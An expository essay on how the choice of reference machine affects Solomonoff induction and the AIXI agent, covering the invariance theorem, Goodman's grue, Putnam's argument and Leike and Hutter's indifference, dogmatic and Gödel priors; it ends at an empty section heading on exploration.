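# The choice of reference machine for AIXI: proposed candidates and why none has been accepted

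## What a reference machine is and what it does inside AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in a world it initially knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which supplies the agent's beliefs, with sequential decision theory, which turns those beliefs into actions. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it, and researchers use it mainly as an ideal for comparison with agents they can build.

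AIXI initially considers simple worlds more probable than complicated ones. Solomonoff's theory measures how simple a world is by writing it as a program for a particular computer, called the reference machine, and counting the program's bits. Any universal Turing machine (UTM), a computer that can run any other computer's programs once they are suitably translated, can serve as the reference machine. There are infinitely many UTMs, and the length of a world's program depends on which one is used.

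### Programs as hypotheses

Suppose a predictor has seen the bits 0101 and must guess the next one. Any program that prints 0101 and then keeps printing amounts to a hypothesis about where the bits come from. Programs whose output begins differently are ruled out. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the history of two principles for dealing with the remaining programs. Epicurus held that one should keep every theory that fits the observations, while William of Occam wanted to discard all but the simplest. Solomonoff's rule is a compromise that keeps every remaining program but gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

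The weight is the chance that ℓ flips of a fair coin spell out that program. For this to work, the computer has to be a monotone Turing machine, which reads its input tape from left to right without going back, writes its output tape from left to right without erasing, and has separate tapes for its working. The input tape holds only 0s and 1s, with no blank to mark where a program ends, so a convention is needed for what counts as the program. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, use the usual convention that a string p is a program for the output x if the machine has read exactly p at the step when it writes the last bit of x. No program for x is then the beginning of another, so their weights cannot add up to more than 1.

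The Solomonoff prior of a string x on the machine U is the total weight of its programs:

```
M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),   summed over all programs p for x on U
```

Equivalently, M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when coin flips fill the input tape. The length of the shortest program in the sum is the Kolmogorov complexity of x on U, written K_U(x). The probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x), by ordinary conditioning. M(x0) and M(x1) sum to less than M(x) because some programs print x and then nothing more, so M is a semimeasure rather than a true probability distribution.

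Troiani and Murfet distinguish deterministic programs from samplers, which read their own code and then use the rest of the input tape as random bits to draw outcomes. The hypothesis "this is a fair coin" is a very short sampler that copies its input to its output. Their paper also constructs a more elaborate sampler that draws a parameter for a statistical model and then generates data from it, refining the parameter as the data grow. Its probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's Bayesian evidence (the average probability that the model gives the data over all its parameter values), however long the data run. One program can therefore bring a family of statistical models into the prior, with a weight set by the length of the program's description on the reference machine.

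### Two hypotheses on two machines

This example uses two invented machines, A and B, and only two of the programs each can run. Alternate prints 01 repeatedly. Switch prints 0101 and then only 1s. Both programs fit the observed bits 0101. Machine A needs 3 bits for Alternate and 7 for Switch, while machine B needs 7 for Alternate and 3 for Switch.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Alternate | 2^(−3) = 1/8 | 2^(−7) = 1/128 |
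| Weight of Switch | 2^(−7) = 1/128 | 2^(−3) = 1/8 |
| Prior odds, Alternate to Switch | 16 to 1 | 1 to 16 |
| Probability that the next bit is 0 | 16/17, about 94% | 1/17, about 6% |

The last row comes from conditioning. On machine A the two programs together give 0101 the weight 17/128, and 16/128 of that belongs to the program that prints a 0 next. (A real universal machine has infinitely many other programs for 0101, which the example ignores.)

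Nothing in the formula favors machine A over machine B, although most people will feel that A has this right and B is perverse. On machine B, Switch is the simple hypothesis and Alternate is the contrived one, which takes more than twice as many bits to state. The fact that Alternate is quicker to describe in English shows only that English resembles machine A on this point.

Evidence can settle the matter. If the next bit is 0, Switch is ruled out on both machines and their predictions agree from then on. Agreement takes longer with a noisy rival. If a fair coin replaces Switch, with the same program lengths and no data yet, each bit that continues the alternating pattern doubles the odds in favour of Alternate. On machine B those odds start at 1 to 16, become even after four such bits, and reach 16 to 1, machine A's starting odds, after eight.

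The choice of machine is separate from the choice of weighting rule. The machine determines the lengths of the programs, and the rule turns each length into a weight, here by halving the weight for every additional bit. Schmidhuber's speed prior, in the form used in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changes only the rule, dividing each program's weight by the number of steps the machine takes to print x.

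Once the rule is in place, the choice of machine determines nearly everything, which follows from a result in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011). A UTM has a code word for every machine it can imitate, and after reading the code word it behaves exactly like that machine. The code word's length is called the translator length. The paper shows that the Solomonoff prior is a weighted average of the output distributions of all monotone machines, with each machine weighted by 2 to the power of minus its translator length.

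The converse has also been proved. For any list of positive weights that sum to at most 1 and that a computer can approximate from below, some universal machine has a Solomonoff prior with exactly those weights. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing a prior, and universality hardly restricts the choice. Somebody with a favourite hypothesis can give it the one-bit code word 0 and put a 1 in front of every other code word. The resulting machine is still universal, and at least half of its prior weight goes to that hypothesis.

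### From predicting to acting

A predictor only watches. AIXI acts, and what it sees depends on what it does, so its hypotheses have to be programs that respond. An environment is a program, possibly with random outcomes, that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It must not look ahead: what it returns in a given cycle may depend on the actions up to that cycle and on no later ones. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, which is easier to read in two:

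```
a_k = arg max(a_k) Σ(o_k r_k) … max(a_m) Σ(o_m r_m)  [r_k + … + r_m] · W

W   = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)),   summed over all programs q
      with U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m
```

Here k is the present cycle and m the last cycle of the agent's life. In each cycle the agent takes an action a and then receives an observation o and a reward r. The environment program q has length ℓ(q), and the reference machine U runs q on the actions a_1 to a_m.

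The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. W is the weight of one possible history of actions, observations and rewards. It is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q that would return exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The history includes the cycles that have already happened, so a program that contradicts the agent's experience contributes nothing. AIXI learns only through this elimination. The bracket holds the reward still to come in that history. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action given what the agent will know by then. They alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it chooses the next, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's replies. The arg max at the front selects the first action of the best plan.

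Leike gives a more general version that replaces the fixed lifetime m with a discount function, which values early rewards above late ones, and applies the rule to policies. A policy gives the agent's next action for every history of actions, observations and rewards. AIXI follows a policy with the highest expected reward under the weighted mixture of environments. To ensure that a best policy exists, Leike assumes finitely many possible actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with its reward) and rewards between 0 and 1. Neither version needs to treat noise separately because, as Hutter points out, a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

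The reference machine appears only in the condition under the last sum, but every comparison between actions depends on it. Suppose an agent has two levers and acts for two cycles. In the environment Left, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In Right, the rewards are swapped. As before, machine A needs 3 bits for Left and 7 for Right, and machine B needs 7 for Left and 3 for Right. On machine A, pulling the left lever first has an expected total reward of (16/17)·2 + (1/17)·1 = 33/17, or about 1.94, because even a wrong first pull reveals which lever to pull in the second cycle. Pulling the right lever first has an expected total of 18/17, or about 1.06. So AIXI on machine A starts with the left lever, and by the same arithmetic AIXI on machine B starts with the right one. If the true environment is Left, the agent on machine A collects 2 and the agent on machine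 B collects 1. The loss is small because a wrong first pull doesn't prevent the agent from pulling the correct lever in the second cycle.

AIXI's early expositions give this dependence little attention. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents AIXI as a universal theory "without adjustable parameters". Hutter writes that fixing finite sets of actions and perceptions, "any reasonable U" and a large lifetime uniquely determines what AIXI does. Apart from ties between equally good actions, that is correct once U is fixed. But the article does not define "reasonable", and U looks very much like an adjustable parameter. Leike says that the definition of AIXI is not unique because the prior depends on the reference machine, and that not every universal machine is a good choice.

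Legg-Hutter intelligence depends on the reference machine, as AIXI does. It scores a policy by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity, and the reference machine determines those weights. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is by definition the upper bound of this score. AIXI gets the highest score whichever machine is chosen, as long as the agent and the score use the same one.

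### Three senses of "universal"

One might hope that the word "universal" already excludes the bad machines. It has more than one meaning, though. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, a paper about averaging over all universal machines, separates three:

- A machine is surjective if for every finite string there is some input that makes the machine print it. Put differently, its prior gives every string a positive probability.
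- A machine U is additively optimal if its prior is, up to a constant factor, at least as large as that of every other machine. For each machine V there must be one number c > 0 such that P_U(x) ≥ c·P_V(x) for all strings x, where P_U(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x on coin-flip input.
- A machine is universal by adjunction if it can emulate every machine after a fixed prefix. Each machine V has its own code word p, no code word is the beginning of another, and U on the input ps does whatever V does on s, for every s.

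Young, like Wood and colleagues, keeps the name UTM for machines that are universal by adjunction.

Each condition in the list is stricter than the one before it. If U emulates V after a prefix of ℓ bits, then a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of all coin-flip inputs begin with that prefix, and U processes the remaining bits of those inputs as V would. So P_U(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ)·P_V(x), and emulation guarantees additive optimality. Additive optimality guarantees surjectivity because, for any string x, some machine prints x with positive probability. An additively optimal machine prints x with at least a fixed fraction of that probability.

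Proving that the hierarchy is strict requires machines that belong to one level but not the next. Young separates surjective from additively optimal with a machine that copies its input to its output. It can print anything, so it is surjective. But a machine that prints zeros forever, whatever its input, gives a string of n zeros probability 1, while the copying machine gives it 2^(−n). No single constant c bounds that ratio for every n, so the copying machine is not additively optimal.

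The difference between additive optimality and emulation is subtler, and Young shows it with a prior that Wood and colleagues constructed. They start from any additively optimal prior, halve the value of every string of two or more bits, and set the values of the strings 0 and 1 to 1/2 each. Halving changes the values by only a constant factor, so the new prior is still additively optimal. But it gives no weight to programs that never print anything. A machine that is universal by adjunction cannot have such a prior, because it must be able to emulate a machine that never prints anything, and the inputs that make it do so carry some weight.

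This last distinction may not matter for prediction. Wood and colleagues observe that the proof of convergence for universal induction needs only the dominance property, and they leave open whether the extra requirements have any benefit.

### A machine that needs every bit twice

The copying machine does no computing, but even a machine that can compute everything need not be additively optimal. Start from a universal machine U and build a machine D that reads its input in pairs. D takes 00 to mean 0 and 11 to mean 1, passes these bits to U, and prints whatever U prints. If it reads 01 or 10, it stops for good. Any program for U runs on D if each bit is written twice, so D can compute everything U can.

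D doubles the length of every program, so a 100-bit program becomes 200 bits long and its weight falls from 2^(−100) to 2^(−200). A machine that needs a fixed 100-bit prefix reduces that program's weight by the same amount. But a 1,000-bit program grows to only 1,100 bits with the prefix, while on D it grows to 2,000. The prefix reduces any program's weight by at most a factor of 2^100, and the invariance theorem guarantees a fixed limit of this kind between machines that can emulate each other. D has no such limit, because the factor grows with the length of the program.

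The proof takes a few lines. Every program p for x on U adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to U's prior and 2^(−2ℓ(p)) to D's. No program for x is shorter than K_U(x). It follows that

```
P_D(x) ≤ 2^(−K_U(x)) · P_U(x)
```

There are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits, each of which outputs at most one n-bit string. So for every n, some n-bit string x has K_U(x) ≥ n, and the ratio of D's prior to U's falls below any positive constant. D is therefore not additively optimal, even though it is surjective and can compute everything.

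A deterministic sequence with a program of fixed length loses only a fixed factor on D, however long the sequence runs, but a fair coin loses much more. Its sampler must read two random bits for every bit it prints, and the two match only half the time, so at every step D gives probability 1/4 to a 0, 1/4 to a 1 and 1/2 to no output.

Additive optimality thus excludes machines that, like D, multiply the length of every program, but it does not decide between machines A and B. The converse result of Wood and colleagues implies that either one, with the 3-bit and 7-bit code words in place, can be completed into a machine that is universal in the strictest of the three senses. That sense requires a finite translator length for every other machine but sets no limit on how long any translator may be.

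## What the choice of machine costs a predictor

Machines A and B gave different predictions for what follows 0101, but one more bit of data could make the predictions agree. The usual defence of Solomonoff prediction generalises this. For any two universal machines, the extra loss from predicting with one instead of the other is at most a fixed number, the translator length, however long the data sequence is.

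### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines, and let t be the prefix of c bits that makes U imitate V. Take the shortest program p for a string x on V. If U receives t followed by p, it does what V does on p, so it prints x. U therefore has a program for x that is only c bits longer than V's shortest one:

```
K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c
```

Swapping the machines gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d, where d is the length of the translator in the other direction. Neither c nor d depends on x, and the two bounds together are called the invariance theorem.

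A matching result holds for the priors. Emulation after a c-bit prefix already guaranteed that M_U(x) is at least 2^(−c) · M_V(x), and the translator in the other direction adds an upper limit:

```
2^(−c) · M_V(x)  ≤  M_U(x)  ≤  2^d · M_V(x)
```

The ratio between the probabilities that two Solomonoff priors give a string stays within the same limits for every string. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) shows how strong this property is by comparing the priors with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 51% of the time. The coins are hard to tell apart, yet the biased coin gives a run of 1,000 heads about 400 million times the probability that the fair coin does, and this ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer.

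### How many wrong guesses

Suppose the data are a deterministic sequence, and the shortest program that prints all of it on U has K bits. At each step the predictor guesses whichever bit it considers more probable. M starts at 1, before any data arrive. When a guess is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so M of the observed string falls by at least half. But M never falls below 2^(−K), the weight of the program that prints the sequence. The predictor therefore makes at most K wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends.

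Rathmanner and Hutter give a finer version: the sum, over all steps, of one minus the probability the predictor assigns to the correct bit is at most K·ln 2, or about 0.69K. For noisy sources, they cite a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. It bounds the expected sum of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones by a similar amount, proportional to the complexity of the source plus a constant.

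If the predictor switches from U to V, the shortest program for the sequence grows by at most d bits, and the limit on wrong guesses rises from K to at most K + d. The table shows what translators of two sizes permit, assuming each is the same length in both directions.

| | 100-bit translators | 10,000-bit translators |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a string's complexity | 100 bits | 10,000 bits |
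| Largest factor between the priors of a string | 2^100, about 10^30 | 2^10,000, about 10^3010 |
| Largest factor between the probabilities of the next bit | 2^200, about 10^60 | 2^20,000, about 10^6020 |
| Largest rise in the limit on wrong guesses | 100 | 10,000 |

How much 10,000 wrong guesses matter depends on how fast the data arrive. A camera that delivers a million bits a second produces 10,000 bits in a hundredth of a second. A predictor that receives one bit a day needs 27 years to collect that many, and under the theorem it could be wrong every day of that time.

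The third row is the least reassuring. The probability of the next bit is a ratio of two values of the prior, M(xb)/M(x), and the machines may differ in opposite directions on the two values, so the factors multiply. Even 100-bit translators allow one predictor to assign a probability near 1 to a next bit of 0 while the other assigns it a probability near 0. The theorem limits the total error over the whole sequence but barely constrains any particular prediction.

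The limit on the total holds for every sequence, though, even one that no program can print. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, measures a predictor's loss at each step as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. He proves that if a mixture gives a predictor the weight w, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that predictor's by at most −log w. The same proof applies to two reference machines. V's prior has a weight of 2^(−c) inside U's, so with logarithms to base 2 the extra loss on U is at most c bits. The comparison assumes that both predictors see the same data whatever they guess, which need not hold for an agent whose actions affect what it sees.

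### Why early predictions are arbitrary

For any data x and any continuation y, there is a universal machine that leads a predictor based on it to predict y after x. Given any universal machine U, we can build such a machine, U′, that first reads ten bits of input. If all ten are 1s, U′ runs the rest of its input on U. Otherwise it prints x followed by y. U′ is universal because it can run any program for U with ten 1s in front. But 1,023 of every 1,024 random inputs make U′ print x and then y, so after seeing x, a predictor based on U′ gives y a probability above 99.9%. For example, if x records a thousand sunrises and y a thousand days of darkness, the predictor gives the darkness that probability after seeing the sunrises.

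If the sun does rise the next morning, the trap no longer works. Every program that prints x and then y has been ruled out, only U's programs are left, and from then on U′ predicts exactly as U does. The predictor has made one wrong guess, with a loss of about ten bits because it gave the sunrise such a low probability. A machine needs more such traps to mislead its predictor repeatedly, and the total extra loss can never exceed the length of the translator that makes it imitate U.

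Rathmanner and Hutter have two replies. The first is that machines like U′ are contrived. The builder of U′ had to know x in advance and wire it into the machine, which they liken to building a long arbitrary number into a computer's hardware. As a test, they suggest that a natural machine should have a short interpreter on some machine that everybody accepts. An interpreter for U′ has to contain x and y, so if these are thousands of random bits, the interpreter is long and U′ fails the test.

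The test works less well when a machine is biased toward something simple. A thousand 0s followed by a thousand 1s has a short description on any machine that most people would accept. An interpreter for a machine biased toward that switch from 0s to 1s can therefore also be short, and the machine may pass. The interpreter's length measures how much information the bias contains, which is a poor guide to how much the bias shifts a prediction.

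Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty for ordinary language in 1955. Call an emerald "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has yet observed it and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the next one will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does. In a language whose basic terms are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" needs the long definition, just as Alternate needs the longer program on machine B. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of a natural machine, and that choosing the most natural one as the standard would be circular.

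Their second reply is that the choice matters only for short data. This is right if the two machines are fixed in advance and the data come from a computable source, because both predictors' probabilities then approach the true ones, and so each other. But how much data counts as short depends on the machines, and for any amount of data someone can build a U′ whose predictor still gets the next bit wrong. McQueen and Müller therefore require the machine to stay fixed as more bits come in.

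The disagreement need not shrink steadily either. Suppose a machine gives its shortest code word to a program that prints a million 0s and then only 1s. While the 0s arrive, a predictor on this machine and one on an ordinary machine both predict more 0s. After the millionth 0, the first predictor gives a high probability to a 1. If the 0s continue, this is its only wrong guess, and it comes after the two predictors have agreed for a million bits.

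A mild form of this occurs on every universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after a run of n ones, the predictor gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of n. A 0 is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million has a shorter description. They point out that the probability is tiny in both cases and that its sum over all n is finite. But which numbers have short descriptions again depends on the machine.

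Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest putting what the predictor already knows in front of the data, so that no string is short. They still list the constants among the theory's disadvantages, writing that its optimality may hold only in the long run and that other methods may do better on short sequences. Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, however much data they see. These sequences must be incomputable, because both predictors end up right on any computable sequence.

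### Convergence and computability

So far the best answer to dependence on the machine is convergence: give the predictors enough data and the choice stops mattering. But the predictors that converge are ones nobody can run, because the Solomonoff prior is incomputable on every universal machine. The usual answer to that problem is approximation. Rathmanner and Hutter quote Solomonoff's remark of 1997 that his theory can serve as a "gold standard" for methods that people can use. Each answer is sensible by itself, but together they lead to a dilemma:

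1. Two Solomonoff priors converge because each gives some probability to everything that the other considers possible.
2. Nobody can compute either of them, so anyone who wants to make a prediction has to use an approximation.
3. A usable approximation has to be computable. It should also be a true probability distribution, because someone whose probabilities break the rules may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose.
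4. Every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
5. Two approximations may rule out different sequences. The condition in step 1 then fails, and nothing guarantees that more data will bring the two together.

The convergence guarantee, that the effect of the choice of machine will fade, therefore holds only for a predictor that nobody can use.

Step 4 comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg gives a short version, which starts with any computable predictor and builds a sequence to defeat it. Each step computes the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and chooses a bit to which the predictor gives 1/2 or less. A computer can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable. The predictor never does better than a coin toss on this sequence, and the probability it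 gives to the first n bits is at most 2^(−n), which shrinks to zero. A Solomonoff predictor makes only finitely many wrong guesses on the same sequence, which also shows that it cannot be computable.

Machines A and B show how step 5 can happen. Suppose each also has a 3-bit program for a fair coin, and we approximate each prior by ignoring all programs longer than five bits. The approximation on A keeps Alternate and the coin, and the one on B keeps Switch and the coin. If the data continue to alternate, the predictor on A becomes almost certain of every next bit. On B, the fifth bit rules out Switch, so only the coin remains and the predictor gives every later bit a probability of 1/2. If the approximation on B had kept the 7-bit program for Alternate, that program would have outweighed the coin by 65,536 to 1 after twenty bits.

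One repair is to raise the limits on program length and running time as the data grow. The search on machine B then includes Alternate, and this disagreement ends. In general, two predictors of this kind will come to agree on any sequence that some program prints quickly enough. But a predictor with rising limits is still computable, so Putnam's recipe produces a sequence that defeats it. Producing that sequence requires running the predictor at every step, so data that take more computation than the predictor can perform remain out of its reach. The dilemma seems to me to take away a guarantee, but not to show that reasonable approximations on different machines usually keep disagreeing.

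A defender can also reply that a person's real probabilities are those of the Solomonoff prior, and that the approximation is only a tool for estimating them, much as a pocket calculator gives a rounded value of π. But the defender must then explain what makes the incomputable prior that person's own. Brains and computers can presumably act only on probabilities they can compute, so two people with different approximations will act differently even if they profess the same ideal.

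Alternatively, everybody could agree to use only approximations that rule out the same sequences. This restores convergence, but by step 4 the excluded sequences include computable ones. The users would then be assuming more about the world than that it is computable, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

### Accepting or resisting relativity

Hutter writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that Solomonoff's prior solves the problem of how to choose prior probabilities, which subjectivists had left open. Rathmanner and Hutter call the prior "completely objective", although they admit in the same treatise that the choice of reference machine is partly subjective. These two statements are consistent only if the choice of machine is harmless, which it isn't when the data sequence is short.

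A more modest position is to assert only what holds on every universal machine. McQueen and Müller adopt this rule in setting out Algorithmic Idealism, a theory in which algorithmic probability gives the chances of what an observer will experience next. Under the rule, the theory can predict that the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s gets longer, but not that the next bit is a 0 with probability 94%. They compare this with calculations in quantum field theory that work only when some quantity is small, which physicists use without defining "small". The rule suits an observer whose memories fill an enormous string, but it gives no forecast to a predictor with fifty bits of data.

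One could instead hold that simplicity is objective, so that some machines measure it correctly and others do not. Machine B would then measure the simplicity of Alternate and Switch incorrectly. This view would settle the choice if anyone could say how to recognise a correct machine. Program length cannot be the test, because measuring it already requires a machine.

Subjective Bayesians have the least trouble with relativity. Sterkenburg traces their view to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. They hold that rationality requires a person's probabilities to be coherent and to change by conditioning on the evidence, but does not determine the starting probabilities. Those express assumptions about the world that nobody can justify absolutely. For them, a reference machine is one way of writing such assumptions down, and people who prefer A make different assumptions from people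 who prefer B. This view gives up the claim to universality, since a prior that expresses one person's assumptions is no more authoritative than anyone else's.

Sterkenburg's own criticism would apply even if everybody agreed on a machine. He presents Solomonoff's theory as an attempt to meet two demands: that a predictor learn every computable pattern and that it be computable itself. Putnam's argument shows that no predictor meets both. Solomonoff's approach, as Leonid Levin later made it precise, relaxes the second demand, but Sterkenburg concludes that a generalised form of Putnam's argument shows that this attempt fails too. He adds that considering only computable sources is already an assumption about nature. A defender can avoid that assumption by claiming only that the predictor does nearly as well as any computable predictor on any data. But the gap can then be as large as −log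 w, and the reference machine sets the weight w.

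## Machines that make an acting agent fail

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so one that expects darkness after a thousand sunrises is corrected the next morning. An agent gets no such correction for actions it doesn't take. If AIXI expects a door to lead to disaster, it avoids the door and may never get evidence about what is behind it.

While AIXI follows a policy, the reward it expects from that policy approaches the reward the policy yields, a result that Leike calls on-policy value convergence. The result does not cover policies that AIXI has rejected.

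In the two-lever example, AIXI could correct a wrong first pull in the second cycle, but mistakes can also be permanent. Suppose the first pull is final. In one world the left lever leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and the right lever to "hell", a reward of 0 in every later cycle. In the other world the levers are swapped. Whichever lever an agent pulls first, it ends up in hell in one of the two worlds, and after m cycles it has lost m. If these worlds have the same program lengths on machines A and B as Left and Right had, a difference of four bits determines which lever the agent pulls, and so whether it ends up in heaven or hell. A predictor with the same machines would make one wrong guess and recover.

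No agent can do well in both of those worlds, so the failure is not really due to the choice of machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), however, constructs machines on which AIXI fails at tasks that a sensible agent would manage.

### The indifference prior

The first construction needs an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. Let U be an ordinary universal machine, and let U′ be a machine whose programs consist of m scrambling bits followed by a program for U. If the k-th scrambling bit is 0, U′ passes the agent's action in cycle k on to the environment, and if it is 1, U′ passes on the opposite action. U′ is still universal, because any program for U runs as before when m zeros are put in front of it.

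With the original two levers and a lifetime of two cycles, the program Left now comes in four versions, which begin with 00, 01, 10 and 11. They are equally long, so they have equal weight. In each cycle, two of them keep the levers as they are and two swap them. Each lever therefore gives a reward with probability 1/2, and the expected total reward is 1 whatever the agent does. On machine A without the scrambling, the best plan had an expected total reward of about 1.94.

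Experience doesn't help the agent, because each cycle has its own scrambling bit. A reward after pulling the left lever is evidence about the first scrambling bit and about the world, but the agent still knows nothing about the second bit. The one-time pad in cryptography uses the same principle, hiding each bit of a message with a fresh random bit.

All actions have equal value, so every policy is optimal for this AIXI, including one that always pulls the wrong lever. Its behaviour depends only on how its designer breaks ties. With more than two actions, a rotation through the list of actions replaces the swap.

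The builder has to know m in advance, because if the agent lives longer than m cycles, its later actions reach the environment unscrambled and the theorem no longer applies. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits. They compare it to the limit on a predictor's wrong guesses, which is also uninformative when the data are short. But a predictor can go on to longer data, while this agent's life ends by cycle m.

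### The dogmatic prior

The second construction makes AIXI follow any computable policy π. Leike's version defines a twin for every environment. The twin behaves like the original as long as the agent's actions agree with π, and gives a reward of 0 forever from the first deviation. A program for the twin needs only the original's program, a program for π to check the actions against, and an instruction for when they differ.

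For a small positive number ε, the dogmatic prior moves a share 1 − ε of each environment's weight to its twin and leaves the remaining ε in place. Every environment keeps some weight, so the prior is still universal.

One would expect experience to expose the threat as false. To see why it doesn't, take a history h in which the agent has always followed π. An environment and its twin give h the same probability, since they differ only after a deviation. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment gave to the history. If P(h) is the probability that the original environments, taken together, give to h, then

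```
weight of the twins after h          (1 − ε) · P(h)       1 − ε
-------------------------------  =  ----------------  =  -------
weight of the originals after h         ε · P(h)            ε
```

A twin and its original assign the same probability to the history h, so P(h) cancels from their odds. Evidence that eliminates a twin also eliminates its original, and after a million cycles the odds on the threat are exactly what they were at the start.

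The rest is a comparison of two values, measured as average reward per cycle (suitably discounted) and so between 0 and 1. Let v be the value that AIXI expects from continuing with π. The twins and the originals agree about v. A deviation earns nothing in the twins and at most 1 in the originals:

```
value of following π       ≥  v
value of deviating once    ≤  (1 − ε) · 0 + ε · 1  =  ε
```

AIXI follows π whenever v is greater than ε. With ε = 0.001, AIXI keeps following a policy with an expected reward of 0.01 per cycle, even if some other action would bring a reward of 1 forever in every original environment. It can deviate only when it expects almost no reward from π. AIXI could refute the twins only by deviating and observing what follows, but the loss of reward they predict keeps it from deviating.

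Leike and Hutter's original proof uses a single twin, which imitates the whole universal mixture until the agent deviates. They also derive a stronger result. For any computable policy and any margin, however small, some universal prior keeps AIXI's value within that margin of the policy's own value in every environment. The margin accounts for the distant future, which discounting makes almost worthless. If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for any policy, some universal prior makes it the only optimal one.

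This affects simple tasks too. On a row of slot machines with unknown odds, AIXI can spend its whole lifetime on any machine that occasionally pays out. In a maze, it can keep circling any loop that yields some reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper about learning among several agents, still gives the dogmatic prior as its notable example of how AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour.

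### One correct bit in three

Both works use prediction as an example. The agent must name the next bit of a sequence, and it earns 1 for a correct bit and 0 for a wrong one. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. It earns 1/3 per cycle on average, while guessing by coin toss earns 1/2. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about π and ε is small enough, AIXI also gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

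AIXI names the wrong bit even when it knows the right one, because it expects hell for contradicting π. It can learn the sequence as well as any Solomonoff predictor can, since there are only two possible bits and each reward reveals which one was correct.

The threat fails if the agent's horizon is a single step, so that only the next reward counts. Leike and Hutter describe such an agent as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Once AIXI has learned the sequence, following π is worth almost nothing in a cycle where π names the wrong bit. Naming the right bit is worth about ε, because the originals have weight ε and would give a reward of 1. Although ε is small, it is more than the value of following π, so AIXI names the right bit. It receives a 1, which eliminates every twin, because they all predicted a 0.

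An agent with a horizon of one step avoids this failure, but it can't plan. It never gives up a reward now for a larger one later, and it places no value on trying an action to learn what it does. This is harmless in sequence prediction, where the agent's guesses don't change the sequence, but most other tasks need an agent that can plan.

The example also shows why the invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI. If ε = 0.001 is small enough here, the dogmatic machine needs a translator of only ten bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Over an infinite sequence, a predictor that uses the dogmatic machine therefore loses at most ten bits more than one that uses the ordinary machine. The agent, however, loses two rewards in every three, which comes to 2,000 after 3,000 cycles and grows without limit. The two priors agree within a constant factor on every history, but the agent chooses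 actions by comparing expected values, and a constant factor can reverse that comparison and keep the agent from ever seeing the data that would correct it.

### The Gödel prior

Leike's thesis adds a third construction, aimed at AIXItl. This is Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each candidate program proposes actions and also states how much reward its policy will earn at least. AIXItl works in three steps:

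1. It goes through all proofs up to a fixed length in some formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.
2. It keeps every program that one of these proofs shows to be honest, meaning that the program never claims more reward than its policy can expect.
3. In each cycle it runs the programs it has kept and takes the action of the one with the highest claim.

To make the second step fail, let q be a program that lists every theorem of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, q never halts. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic cannot prove that q never halts. In cycle k, a machine U′ first runs q for k steps. If q has halted, U′ outputs a claimed value of 2, which is false because no policy can earn more than 1. Otherwise U′ behaves like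 an ordinary machine U.

Peano arithmetic can prove that if q ever halts, no program on U′ is honest. So a proof that some program is honest would also prove that q never halts, and Peano arithmetic has no such proof. AIXItl therefore keeps no programs and has no action to take, however high its limits on time, program length and proof length. A stronger formal system can help, but someone can then build another reference machine that makes AIXItl fail with that system too.

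Since q never halts, U′ and U behave identically. Each environment has the same weight under both machines, and the unbounded AIXI acts the same on both. The failure comes from how the machine is written down, so a test of prior weights alone would never detect it. Leike proposes dropping AIXItl, which he considers needlessly complicated. A program can approximate a nearly optimal AIXI without proofs by improving its answer for as long as it runs. Its answer will eventually be close to the right one, though nobody can tell when. The other two constructions still affect this program.

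### Exploration as a remedy

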